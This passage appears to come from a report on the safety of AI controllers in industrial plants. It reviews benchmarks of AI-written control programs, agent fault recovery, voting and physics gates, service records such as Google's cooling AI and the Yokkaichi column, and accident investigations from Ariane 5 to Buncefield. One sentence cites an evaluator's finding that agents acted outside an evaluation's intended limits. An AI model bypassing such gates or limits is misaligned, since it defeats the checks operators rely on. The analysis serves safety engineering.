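The proof assumes that the schema permits the correct answer and that the model's reasoning before the answer is unchanged. A plant schema with no way to report a fault violates the first assumption, and one that requires a command before any reasoning violates the second. Ray's calendar result may also be due to a violation of the first assumption. If the schema blocked the spacing or field order that the model normally used, it would have blocked the model's correct text even though it allowed the content.

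Despite the disagreement, Ray, Fan and Lee and colleagues all recommend the same design, in which the model reasons freely before it fills in the form. In Fan's tests, this recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. A plant should still compare how many commands are correct with and without enforcement on its own model and schema, since these experiments used mathematics, puzzles and calendar entries.

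### Control programs that compile and still fail

Compiling a control program checks its form. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 programming tasks and compared each program with a reference after every scan (one pass of reading the inputs, running the program and updating the outputs). On average, 85% of the programs compiled and 75% behaved correctly. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached 97% and 84%.

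Many errors lasted only a few scans, but even a brief error can open a valve or start a pump. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 98 of the 157 behavioural failures that Chen and colleagues examined, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. About two-thirds of the failures came from wrongly updated outputs, arithmetic errors, or errors in timing and the order of operations.

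Chen and colleagues then had each model write five versions, repair those that did not compile, and choose one using tests that the same model had written beforehand. The share of correct programs rose from 75% to 83%. But the gap between the share that compiled and the share that worked grew slightly, from 10.3 to 11.6 percentage points, so the method did not make compilation a better sign of correctness.

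A reference program shows the correct outputs but not their effect on equipment. In *PLCWorld*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) connected AI-written programs to simulated machines that position equipment or move workpieces. Six models each made three separate attempts at each of 100 tasks, without testing or correcting their programs. Each set of programs ran under 473 combinations of task and conditions. GPT-5.5 completed 84% of the easy and medium cases but 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 97% of the easy cases and 14% of the hard ones. Reference programs succeeded in every case, so the tasks were possible.

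On the hard cases, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the motion-control runs and 32% of the material-handling runs. Some runs completed the task but broke a rule on the way, so Kim and colleagues count task completion and rule violations separately. In a typical error, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its permitted range, the lift goes up without the workpiece. The tank's program would have the same weakness if it assumed that the valve always takes 60 seconds.

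### Adding compilers and test runs

*SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent that checks and repairs its own control programs. One experiment added the checks one at a time, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 65 tasks based on descriptions of industrial plants.

| Checks available to the agent | Programs that compile | Outputs that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 23.1% |
| Review against the specification | 70.8% | 30.3% |
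| Review and compiler | 83.1% | 43.7% |
| Review, compiler and test runs | 84.6% | 54.1% |

Test runs raised the share of programs that behaved correctly by 10 percentage points but barely changed the share that compiled. In one example, the plant needed a set point of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. The agent's program compiled but sent 2,500 in both cases. A test run that forced the low-flow condition exposed the error, and the agent fixed it.

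With every check in place, 46% of the output comparisons still failed. Some outputs were missing and a few programs did not run, but the largest group of failures, 24% of all comparisons, had wrong values. More than two-thirds of those wrong values occurred while a measurement was beyond its limit, when a plant most needs correct control.

The formal checker in *SemaPLC* reached a conclusion on 76% of properties in programs with neither timers nor fractional numbers, but on none of the 174 properties it examined in 32 programs with timers. The tank's valve logic depends on timing, so checking it could also be inconclusive.

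These gains did not appear in other tests. Kim and colleagues ran adapted versions of SemaPLC and three other generate-and-check methods, all with GPT-5.5. On the 170 hard cases, GPT-5.5 alone completed 46, SemaPLC completed 18, and the other three methods completed 44, 29 and 20. Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o, and it passed 46% of their tasks, compared with 73% for GPT-4o alone. Both groups used adapted versions and limited budgets, which may have put the methods at a disadvantage. Even so, an agent that checks its own work may be no better than the model inside it.

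One failure in Kim and colleagues' experiments shows why. An agent wrote a program and the formal properties used to check it, and the program passed. Both required a receiver to confirm that it held the workpiece before the gripper let go. In the simulated plant, the receiver could confirm only after the release, so the machine waited forever. The check missed the error because the properties contained the same misunderstanding of the sensor as the program.

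### Recovering from faults in a simulated plant

*From Detection to Action* (2026) tests agents that choose a response after something breaks. The plant is a simulated mixing station with four tanks, a main pump and a bypass pump. A planning agent picks the next operating state, an action agent picks the pumps and valves, and a simulator runs the proposal. Fixed rules then accept the result or send it back with an explanation.

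GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in all 50 runs, ten for each of five faults, and never needed a correction. By the rule for failure-free trials, 50 successes support a failure probability below 6%, though repeated runs of five faults are weaker evidence than runs of 50 different faults. GPT-4o mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs. When the main pump was degraded, it often produced a correct plan but then switched that pump on. When a sensor failed, it sometimes chose the bypass although the normal route still worked. Sending proposals back led to success in only 44% of the runs that needed correction in the pump case and 33% in the sensor case.

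Neither model left out a pump or valve that the plan required, so the equipment errors were all additions. An interface that offers only the equipment allowed in the chosen state would therefore have prevented the pump error, but not the wrong choice of route.

GPT-4.1 mini's runs took 33 seconds on average. The tank's level would rise 0.16 m in that time at full inflow, so such an agent would need a fast monitor beneath it. The agents were also told which fault had occurred, and identifying the fault may be harder than choosing the response.

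The right check for a proposed action depends on the type of action. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends checking a change of operating mode against written rules and a change of set point by simulation. A list of permitted states can rule out the use of a forbidden pump, but a set point within its allowed range may still make the level overshoot.

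Agents may also follow familiar patterns without noticing that the situation has changed. *DiagnosticIQ* tests how well models recommend maintenance actions from engineers' rules. When the condition in a rule was reversed, leading models still chose the original action 49% to 63% of the time. For the tank, this would be like closing the inlet when the level is low.

### Votes and physics checks

Several models can vote on an action before it takes effect. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, He and Yu (2026) tested this on 500 scenarios in which an agent proposes a change to cloud computing systems, such as opening a firewall. Models from different families, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator, examine the proposal and its evidence with read-only access. A separate gate carries out the change only if the weighted vote passes and no specialist with a veto objects.

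A single validating model approved 18.5% of unsafe proposals, and the panel approved 0.3%. The median delay was between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. If three models each approved 18.5% of unsafe proposals independently and all had to agree, they would approve 0.6%. The panel approved fewer than that, even though models tend to share errors. Its different roles and vetoes may explain this, but there is little evidence for so low a rate, because 0.3% of 500 scenarios is one or two cases. The safety results also exclude ambiguous scenarios, where a second opinion would be most useful.

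The scenarios involved software, so the result is limited evidence about physical plants. If every voter receives a level of 9 m from a stuck gauge, the panel can unanimously approve an action that causes an overflow. A panel can also reduce unsafe approvals by refusing more proposals of every kind, so operators would need to measure how many safe actions the panel blocks.

In *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), learned models propose an action, a rules engine checks it against fixed limits, and a validated physical simulation or algorithm, rather than more models, makes the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a model's confidence cannot replace this check, because the model may be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered.

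Their strongest engineering results come from setting up simulations of airflow around aircraft. On shapes the system had not seen, the share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% in 100 attempts. When the rules engine was removed, a measure of how well the simulations captured the thin layer of air next to the surface fell by 13 points. In a separate test, retrieving facts from a structured database and specialising the model for its role raised success in operating visualisation software from 55% to 75%.

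These tests measured useful engineering work, and a failed simulation wastes only computing time. For nuclear power, Grosvenor and colleagues report that their training method transferred to detecting anomalies in reactor data, but a simulation good enough to control a small reactor is still only planned. The airflow results therefore do not show how often physics checks would stop a dangerous reactor command.

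Voting and physics checks work only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents in a July 2026 evaluation had acted outside the evaluation's intended limits. Failure figures for passive equipment may therefore not apply to agents.

### Operators who check AI advice

All these results are for models and automatic checks, so they don't show how often a person reviewing the advice would catch an error. The error figures for Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen forecaster, for example, measure the model's accuracy, not the operators' decisions. Operators could still respond late to an accurate forecast or catch an inaccurate one.

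Misra and colleagues think operators may accept wrong advice that sounds certain and ignore correct advice that sounds doubtful. They call for studies with real operators, because ADMITBench cannot measure alarm fatigue or excessive trust. He and Yu argue that someone who reviews dozens of harmless requests an hour will start to approve them carelessly. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

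Lack of time alone can make careful review impossible. If an agent makes 30 recommendations an hour, the operator has two minutes to review each one. If a proper check against the flow meter and the procedure takes five minutes, the operator must skip some recommendations or check all of them less thoroughly.

A plant could measure the effect by inserting wrong advice at known times in a simulator and varying the number of recommendations and the time allowed. It would need to count both the wrong advice that operators accept and the correct advice they reject. Operators would have to catch 30 errors in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that they miss fewer than 1 in 10. If only 1 recommendation in 100 is wrong, as might happen in service, the trial needs about 3,000 recommendations. Making errors more common would shorten the trial, but operators who see frequent mistakes are likely to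 check more carefully than those who have seen none for months.

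## The record of AI controllers and monitors in service

Service records can reveal faults that researchers did not think to simulate, because a working plant has worn valves, changing weather and real operators. Only a few AI controllers have a published service record, and most of the information comes from the companies that built or bought them.

### Cooling at Google's data centres

From 2016, Google used a learned model to recommend settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment in its data centres, and managers decided whether to use them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this cut the energy used for cooling by about 40%. But the operators found that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble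 and Gao, 2018). By August 2018, Google had put the AI in direct control of cooling at several sites.

The AI acts every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors at the site.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperature that would follow from different combinations of actions.
3. The software discards actions in which it has low confidence or that break limits set by the operators, and picks the one that should use the least energy.
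4. The control system at the site checks that action against its own limits and carries it out.

The on-site check is the most useful of these safeguards because it still works if the cloud software is faulty. It adds less protection if both checks use the same incorrect limit or temperature reading.

Operators can leave AI mode at any time, which returns control to the site's conventional rules. The system also switches automatically to a neutral state if the AI violates a limit. A Simplex monitor would switch before the violation. Switching afterwards is reasonable for cooling if the limits are well below the temperature at which servers fail, but Gamble and Gao do not give the limits.

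Google reports that cooling systems under the AI's direct control used 12% less energy per unit of cooling at launch, and about 30% less nine months later. Both figures compare the sites with their own past performance, so other changes there could account for part of the saving. Google also kept the AI within a narrow operating range for safety and accepted a smaller saving in return, which may help to explain why direct control saved less than the 40% reported for the advisory system.

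There is little evidence about present use. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes the system as running across Google's data centres, but it gives the old figure of 40% for the saving.

### A distillation column in Japan

A chemical plant at Yokkaichi in Japan distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until 2022, when ENEOS Materials took it over. Most of the process already ran automatically, but sudden weather changes disturbed one distillation column more than conventional control could handle. Operators adjusted two of its valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

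The equipment supplier Yokogawa used a simulator to train a controller for these valves by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score that rewards good results. Engineers then used past plant data, including data from times when something had gone wrong, to check how the controller would have acted. For the next six months, operators read its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted.

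From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days. Yokogawa (2022) reports that every product met its specification. An ENEOS manager told Control Global that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the AI's commands, and the plant kept its existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown. Operators could also stop the AI and return to the ordinary control system.

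The fallback was partly manual. The ordinary control system had never managed these two valves, so when it took over again, a person had to go back to adjusting them every 15 minutes. This is a good fallback while operators remember how to do the job, but after several years of AI control, fewer of them will have practised it. Pendleton and colleagues have a similar concern about infrastructure in general. They expect AI to displace workers and leave people fewer chances to intervene.

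The 35 days passed without a manual takeover, but some operators wanted one. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not expected. The AI stayed on and the column ran well. Still, operators who are meant to be a safeguard should not need permission to intervene, and a service record should count such calls as near misses.

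The AI went back into use after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced its formal adoption after almost a year of tests, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control. By 2026 the AI had been in routine use for more than four years, and ENEOS reported no problems related to the model. The AI keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reduce the deviation to about 2%.

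The published accounts differ on which model ran for the 840 hours. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. The later customer account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. The two accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If a new version did start in April, the 840 hours were logged by the earlier version and are not direct evidence about the model now in use.

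### Gas processing and refining since 2025

Yokogawa has since applied the same learning method to a larger and more hazardous process. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI controllers jointly run the removal of acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas. According to Yokogawa (2025), the AI controls the process directly, and this control was introduced in three phases after training and tests on a simulator. The controllers work through the plant's existing control system so that its safety functions still apply. The announcement does not explain who or what takes over if the AI stops.

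In the first results, the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases, fell by 10% to 15%, and electricity use fell by about 5%. Operators also intervened much less often. These figures come from the supplier, which published them while the detailed evaluation was still under way.

Other recent projects leave the decision with people. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical company, uses learned models at Marl and Antwerp to recommend operating conditions within seconds. The models draw on more than a million precomputed simulations, and operators review the advice before changing anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after the company introduced the operator display in late 2024. That result comes from a paper by Evonik's own researchers, and a before-and-after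 comparison cannot rule out other causes.

Evonik is also working on sending the models' results directly to the control system, which would turn them from advisory models into learned controllers, as happened at Google. Years of good results while operators screened the recommendations would not show how the models perform alone, unless the company had recorded which recommendations the operators rejected and why.

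At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, a Honeywell system warns operators of trouble in a delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil residue until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that the system forecast five potential events during the pilot, on average 12 minutes before the alarms. That is often enough time for an operator to act. The report doesn't give the number of missed events or false warnings, which a refinery would also need to judge the system.

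Some announcements of refinery AI concern systems even further removed from operating the valves, so they are not evidence about the safety of AI control. Aramco uses learned models from Emerson to plan refinery production, according to Computer Weekly's *Saudi Aramco deploys AI refinery system with Emerson*. Honeywell's planned platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria would help engineers find bottlenecks. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* gives a benefit of $60 million a year, which is Honeywell's own estimate.

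### A monitor that takes over from pilots

The best-documented runtime monitor in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against human error. It stops fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they faint in a hard turn or lose their sense of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of this kind account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the system with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL).

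The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict whether a collision is imminent. If so, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

Height alone would be a poor trigger, just as level alone was for the tank. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) on an F-16 crash in Michigan considers a 45-degree dive at 550 knots, with the engine at idle and the speed brakes out. Recovery takes about 2,000 feet with a 7 g pull-up and 3,500 to 4,000 feet with a 4 g pull-up. At 3,000 feet above flat ground, the aircraft can therefore still recover at 7 g but not at 4 g. When the monitor should start the recovery depends on which pull-up it will use.

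Hobbs and colleagues describe how Auto GCAS saved a student pilot who fainted in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned of the altitude and the instructor shouted three times over the radio, but the pilot was unconscious and could not respond. Auto GCAS engaged at about the time of the third shout and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science reported two other cases in which the system engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet, and the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped complete it.

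Published counts of the aircraft and pilots saved differ. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* lists 12 F-16s and three F-22s. None of these counts has a clear date, so the total at the end of 2026 may be higher.

Unnecessary activations are harder to assess. A former F-16 pilot writing for Fighter Sweep recalls that an older system that could only warn pilots gave nuisance alarms and false orders to pull up. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment to act, which should make such errors rarer because pilots often fly low on purpose. Lockheed Martin's account does not include a figure for how often Auto GCAS has taken control unnecessarily. That figure matters because pilots who distrust the system may override it when they should not.

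The monitor also depends on GPS and the terrain map, according to AFRL, and it needs electrical power. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 crashed in South Korea after a partial electrical failure 11 seconds into its flight. In less than 30 seconds, that one failure disabled both the inertial navigation, which shows the pilot the horizon, and Auto GCAS, which protects against the pilot's errors.

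The aircraft in the Michigan crash did not have Auto GCAS. Its older system was designed to warn the pilot when

height above ground ≤ height lost in a 4 g pull-up + safety margin.

This is a sensible rule, but the aircraft's steep angle put the ground outside the range of the altimeter on its underside, so no warning came. Auto GCAS, the newer system, does not rely on that altimeter alone, but it might not have worked either because the aircraft had also lost its GPS signal.

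AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, which amounts to a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.02. Service experience alone cannot yet confirm this. Fifteen saves in 15 attempts would show with 95% confidence only that the PFD is below about 0.18, and supporting 0.02 would take about 150 saves without a failure. A list of saves also omits any failed attempts. The saves are still strong evidence that the monitor is useful, since each aircraft would probably have crashed without it.

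Applying this record to AI requires care because pilots rarely need rescuing. Lockheed Martin says more than 600 F-16s have the system. Even if all 12 saves came within five years, the rate would be about one per 250 aircraft-years. A learned controller that made dangerous errors every month would need its monitor to intervene far more often.

### The cases compared

| Case | Authority | Typed limits | Monitor | Fallback | Operating time | Published failures |
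|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling | Direct control | Operators' limits, checked in the cloud and on site | Automatic check for violations | Conventional rules on site | Nine months by 2018, several sites | None |
| Yokkaichi column | Direct control of two valves | Fixed rules | Alarms, interlocks and operators | Operators adjust the valves | 840 hours in the trial, over four years in all | None |
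| Fadhili gas plant | Direct control | Not stated | Existing safety functions | Not stated | Not stated | None |
| Evonik | Advice | Not needed, since the AI sends no commands | Operators review the advice | Operators carry on without it | Since late 2024 | None |
| Port Arthur refinery | Advice | Not needed, since the AI sends no commands | Existing alarms and operators | Operators carry on without it | Not stated | None |
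| Auto GCAS | Pilot flies, monitor can take over | Not stated | Prediction of ground collision | Wings level, then 5 g pull-up | Since 2014, over 600 F-16s | Lost in an electrical failure |

### Hours of operation and missing reports

By the rule for failure-free operation, the 840-hour Yokkaichi trial supports only a failure rate below one in 280 hours, or about one every 12 days. Four years without a failure is an achievement for a learned controller, but it would support only a rate below one in 16 months. The example tank's AI needed 30 years of evidence to support its claim of 0.1 overfills a year. Eight identical columns running the same version for four years without a failure would provide enough.

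The Google figures are harder to use because Gamble and Gao give neither the number of sites nor the hours the AI was in control at each. Nine months without a failure at one site would support a failure rate below one every three months, and several sites would support a lower rate. They also do not report how often the local system rejected an action or operators left AI mode.

Even the four years at Yokkaichi count as failure-free only by ENEOS's own description, "without model-related problems". ENEOS might not count an operator takeover as a problem if the column stayed within its limits, or an interlock that activated as designed. For a safety calculation, either event could mean that another safeguard caught a dangerous error. ENEOS reports no takeovers during the 35-day trial but doesn't say how many have occurred since.

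Companies also choose which projects to publicise. Suppose 50 plants each run a learned controller for a year, and each controller causes one dangerous error a year on average. If the errors are random and independent, about 18 of the plants will have none. Those 18 could each publish a perfect record, and a reader who saw only their reports would conclude that the controllers were safe. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article on the Yokkaichi plant, so even the customer's account reached readers through the supplier's publicity.

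A plant could make its record much more useful by publishing, for each version of the model, the hours in control and the number of trips, operator takeovers and commands rejected by the limits. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the AI seldom makes mistakes or the people and equipment around it often correct them. Companies may hesitate to release the figures because a high count of rejected commands looks bad even when the safeguards have worked well.

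None of the controllers in the table runs a power grid or a water supply. At Yokkaichi, operators can take back control of the valves and have about 15 minutes between adjustments. A grid may allow only seconds, and a town's water supply cannot simply stop. Good results on a distillation column are therefore weak evidence for AI control of a grid, however many hours the column runs.

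## What accident and outage investigations show

Companies seldom publish how often a safeguard corrected their AI, but after a large failure, investigators often reconstruct in detail how a fault got past the checks around it. Most of the failures below involved only ordinary software, instruments and people. Their lessons for AI components concern what surrounds a component, such as the messages it receives or the action that follows a failed check. These cases don't show how often a learned model makes mistakes.

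### A number that did not fit

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement for the main computer. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. The failure took less than three seconds:

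1. The standby unit tried to convert a 64-bit number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the unit shut down.
2. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later.
3. As it stopped, the active unit sent a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that did not exist, and the force of the air broke up the rocket.

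Engineers had written this software for Ariane 4, which gained horizontal velocity only a fifth as fast. They had found seven variables at risk of this error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that their values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification. The calculation served no purpose after lift-off. Ariane 4 kept it running for a while so that an interrupted countdown could restart quickly, and Ariane 5 inherited this feature.

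A simple range check would not have saved the Ariane 5 rocket, because its inertial reference computer did detect that the number didn't fit. The specification then required that computer to shut down, on the assumption that errors come from random hardware faults and that the backup still works. A declared message type would have stopped the main computer from reading diagnostics as flight data, but by then neither inertial reference computer was supplying the rocket's attitude.

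A documented contract stating the largest horizontal velocity the unit could handle would probably have helped more. Engineers could then have compared that limit with the planned trajectory before launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board wanted such limits declared for every mission-critical device. It also recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error.

A plant that takes over an AI component from another site, with a second copy on standby, runs the same risk.

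### Units that broke a written agreement

The Mars Climate Orbiter had a correct interface specification, but one of its ground programs did not follow it. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds. The specification required newton-seconds, and the navigation software treated the values as newton-seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the software would have read a firing of 10 pound-force seconds, or 44.5 newton-seconds, as 10 newton-seconds.

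Each error was small, but there were many. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the lopsided solar array, so the spacecraft fired these thrusters 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. They planned for it to pass 226 km above Mars, and it could have survived at 80 km. Later calculations put its closest approach on 23 September 1999 at 57 km.

A unit check in the software would have rejected the file. A range check might have passed it, because a number 4.45 times too small can look like a normal value for a smaller firing.

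Better measurement could also have exposed the error. The navigators tracked the spacecraft by the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only its speed along the line to Earth, but the thrusters pushed mostly at right angles to that line. Similarly, the flow meter on the example tank can never show the level. The spacecraft calculated the firings in the correct units and sent the results to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. NASA concluded that an early comparison with the tracking data might have uncovered the problem.

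The navigators noticed odd values within about a week of starting to use the files in April 1999, but they pursued them by email instead of through the formal anomaly-reporting process. About an hour before arrival, new tracking data indicated a closest approach as low as 110 km. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre, but nobody had completed the tests and procedures for it. Plant operators can likewise have a good measurement but no practised response to it.

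### Updates that reached every machine at once

On 19 July 2024, an update to a security program crashed Windows computers around the world. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained new rules for recognising attacks, which the program compared with activity on each computer. The definition of this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20.

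The mismatch had gone unnoticed since February because every earlier rule, including those in the 12 automated test cases, accepted any value in the 21st field. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the program looked for a 21st input, read memory beyond the end of its list and crashed the computer. Ten days later, about 99% of the affected product's Windows installations were back online.

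A validator had checked the new rules before release, but only against the definition, which specified 21 inputs, and not against the program that would read them. CrowdStrike has since added a check that counts the inputs when engineers build the program, and another that runs on each computer before the program reads an input. Either would have prevented the crashes. The faulty rules were separate from the company's learned models, so this was not an AI failure. But an AI component can have the same gap if engineers test its messages against a separately maintained schema and never test that schema against the receiving program.

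Sixteen months later, another update stopped software that did contain a learned model. Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, uses the model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. The company rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network so the model could keep up with new attacks.

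On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a file that normally listed about 60 features. The software that read the file reserved memory in advance for up to 200 features, and the duplicates pushed the file past that limit. The software detected the excess but had no code to handle the error, so the program that routes traffic stopped and visitors saw error pages.

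An older version of the program kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. In the tank example, the first failure is like a controller that stops, and the second is like a gauge that reads zero while the tank fills. The second is more dangerous for the tank because the controller would keep filling it.

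The size limit was a simple typed interface, and it detected the bad file, but the system had no fallback, such as continuing with the last good file. Engineers installed an earlier file by hand about three hours after the first errors.

Engineers took so long to find the cause partly because the symptoms were misleading. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, hosted elsewhere, went down by coincidence. Debugging tools also used so much processor time on the errors that they slowed traffic. A timeline showing which file each machine had loaded would probably have helped engineers find the cause sooner.

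CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both sent the faulty data to all their machines almost at once. CrowdStrike now releases such data in stages. InfoQ (2026) reports that a second Cloudflare outage, on 5 December 2025, affected about 28% of the applications behind its network for 25 minutes, and that the company then planned to release configuration changes in stages too. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced in May that this work was complete. Cloudflare (2026) traces an outage on 20 February to a change made under the same programme to automate a risky manual step.

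Staged release works best for faults that appear quickly, as both of these did. Suppose a company updates the AI on one tank and waits a day before updating the others. It will almost certainly notice if the new version crashes, but if the new version causes one overfill per tank per month, the one-day trial has only about a 3% chance of revealing it. A learned model therefore needs either longer stages than a configuration file or simulated tests before the first stage.

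### Alarms that stopped and alarms that flooded

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut off electricity to 50 million people in eight US states and Canada. FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on a program that, according to IT World Canada, gave operators visual and audible signs of events. Early that afternoon, the program stopped working without any warning to show that it had. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees, and they took no action that might have contained the outage.

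When an alarm program is silent, operators cannot tell whether the grid is healthy or the program has failed. A simple remedy is a heartbeat, a test message that the program sends every minute or so to a separate device. If the message doesn't arrive, the device sounds an alarm. A runtime monitor on an AI component needs a heartbeat too, because it also goes silent when it crashes.

Investigators of the 2003 blackout differed on how much the software was to blame. The Register (2004) reports that the official final report listed the alarm system's silent failure as a direct cause. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, North America's grid reliability body, rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". It attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, including those responsible for keeping trees away from the lines.

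The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* supports part of both accounts. The first group of causes it lists concerns FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its grid's condition, including the lack of an effective way to calculate what would happen if more equipment failed. At 13:13, one operator was worried about low voltage and asked for more support. A heartbeat signal would have revealed that the alarm program had failed, but operators would still have needed to calculate the effects of further equipment failures to decide what to do.

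Too many alarms can leave operators badly informed. At a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a lightning storm upset several units on 24 July 1994, and an explosion followed about five hours later. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and liquid built up behind it. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

Nobody can diagnose a plant when alarms arrive that fast, and an extra detector would have added to the flood. Comparing the liquid entering and leaving the vessel would have been more useful, since it could have shown that no liquid was passing through the valve. AI components increase the risk of such floods if each has its own alarm, because one failed sensor can make several models report unfamiliar inputs at once.

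### Three layers that failed at Buncefield

The petrol tank that overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England had a level gauge and a separate high-level switch, much like the example tank. *Buncefield*, a report by Britain's safety and environmental regulators acting as the COMAH Competent Authority, describes the sequence of events on 10 and 11 December 2005.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol starts to flow into the tank |
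| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, so the three alarms that depend on it cannot sound |
| 05:37 | Petrol overflows, and the high-level switch has not closed the valves |
| 06:01 | Staff raise the fire alarm, which starts a water pump, and the vapour cloud explodes |

More than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in the working position, but the supplier had not explained this. The contractor who installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in, or fall into, a position that disabled the switch after a test. The usual formula for a trip's probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that every test leaves the device as good as new, but a test could leave this switch disabled,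 with a PFD of 1. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* later told other sites that returning the lever to the correct position was critical.

The gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, or about 50 times a year. The example calculation assumed 0.1 overfills a year. Not every stuck gauge leads to an overfill, because supervisors often noticed the fault and reset the gauge, but a plant whose gauge stuck this often could not justify a figure that low. The depot's electronic defect log did not include these failures, so the manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

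The wall around the tank, meant to contain a spill, also failed. Its joints leaked fuel and firefighting water, and staff had seen leaks there before. The gauge, the switch and the wall had no parts in common, but poor maintenance was a shared cause of their failures. The same site managers were responsible for all three, and one contractor had both installed the switch and maintained the gauge. An analyst who looked only at the equipment would have missed this and called the three independent.

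A typed interface could not have caught the stuck reading, which had the right form and lay within the normal range. A runtime monitor using the same gauge would also have missed it. Comparing the level with the inflow could have revealed the fault during the two and a half hours available. Later versions of the gauge's software could make this comparison, but the supervisors had no separate measurement of the flow in this pipeline. Shortly before the explosion, the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge.

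The control screen also displayed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected, and several supervisors did not know this. A button for switching off an AI controller should get the same regular testing as a trip.

### Safeguards that acted wrongly or came under attack

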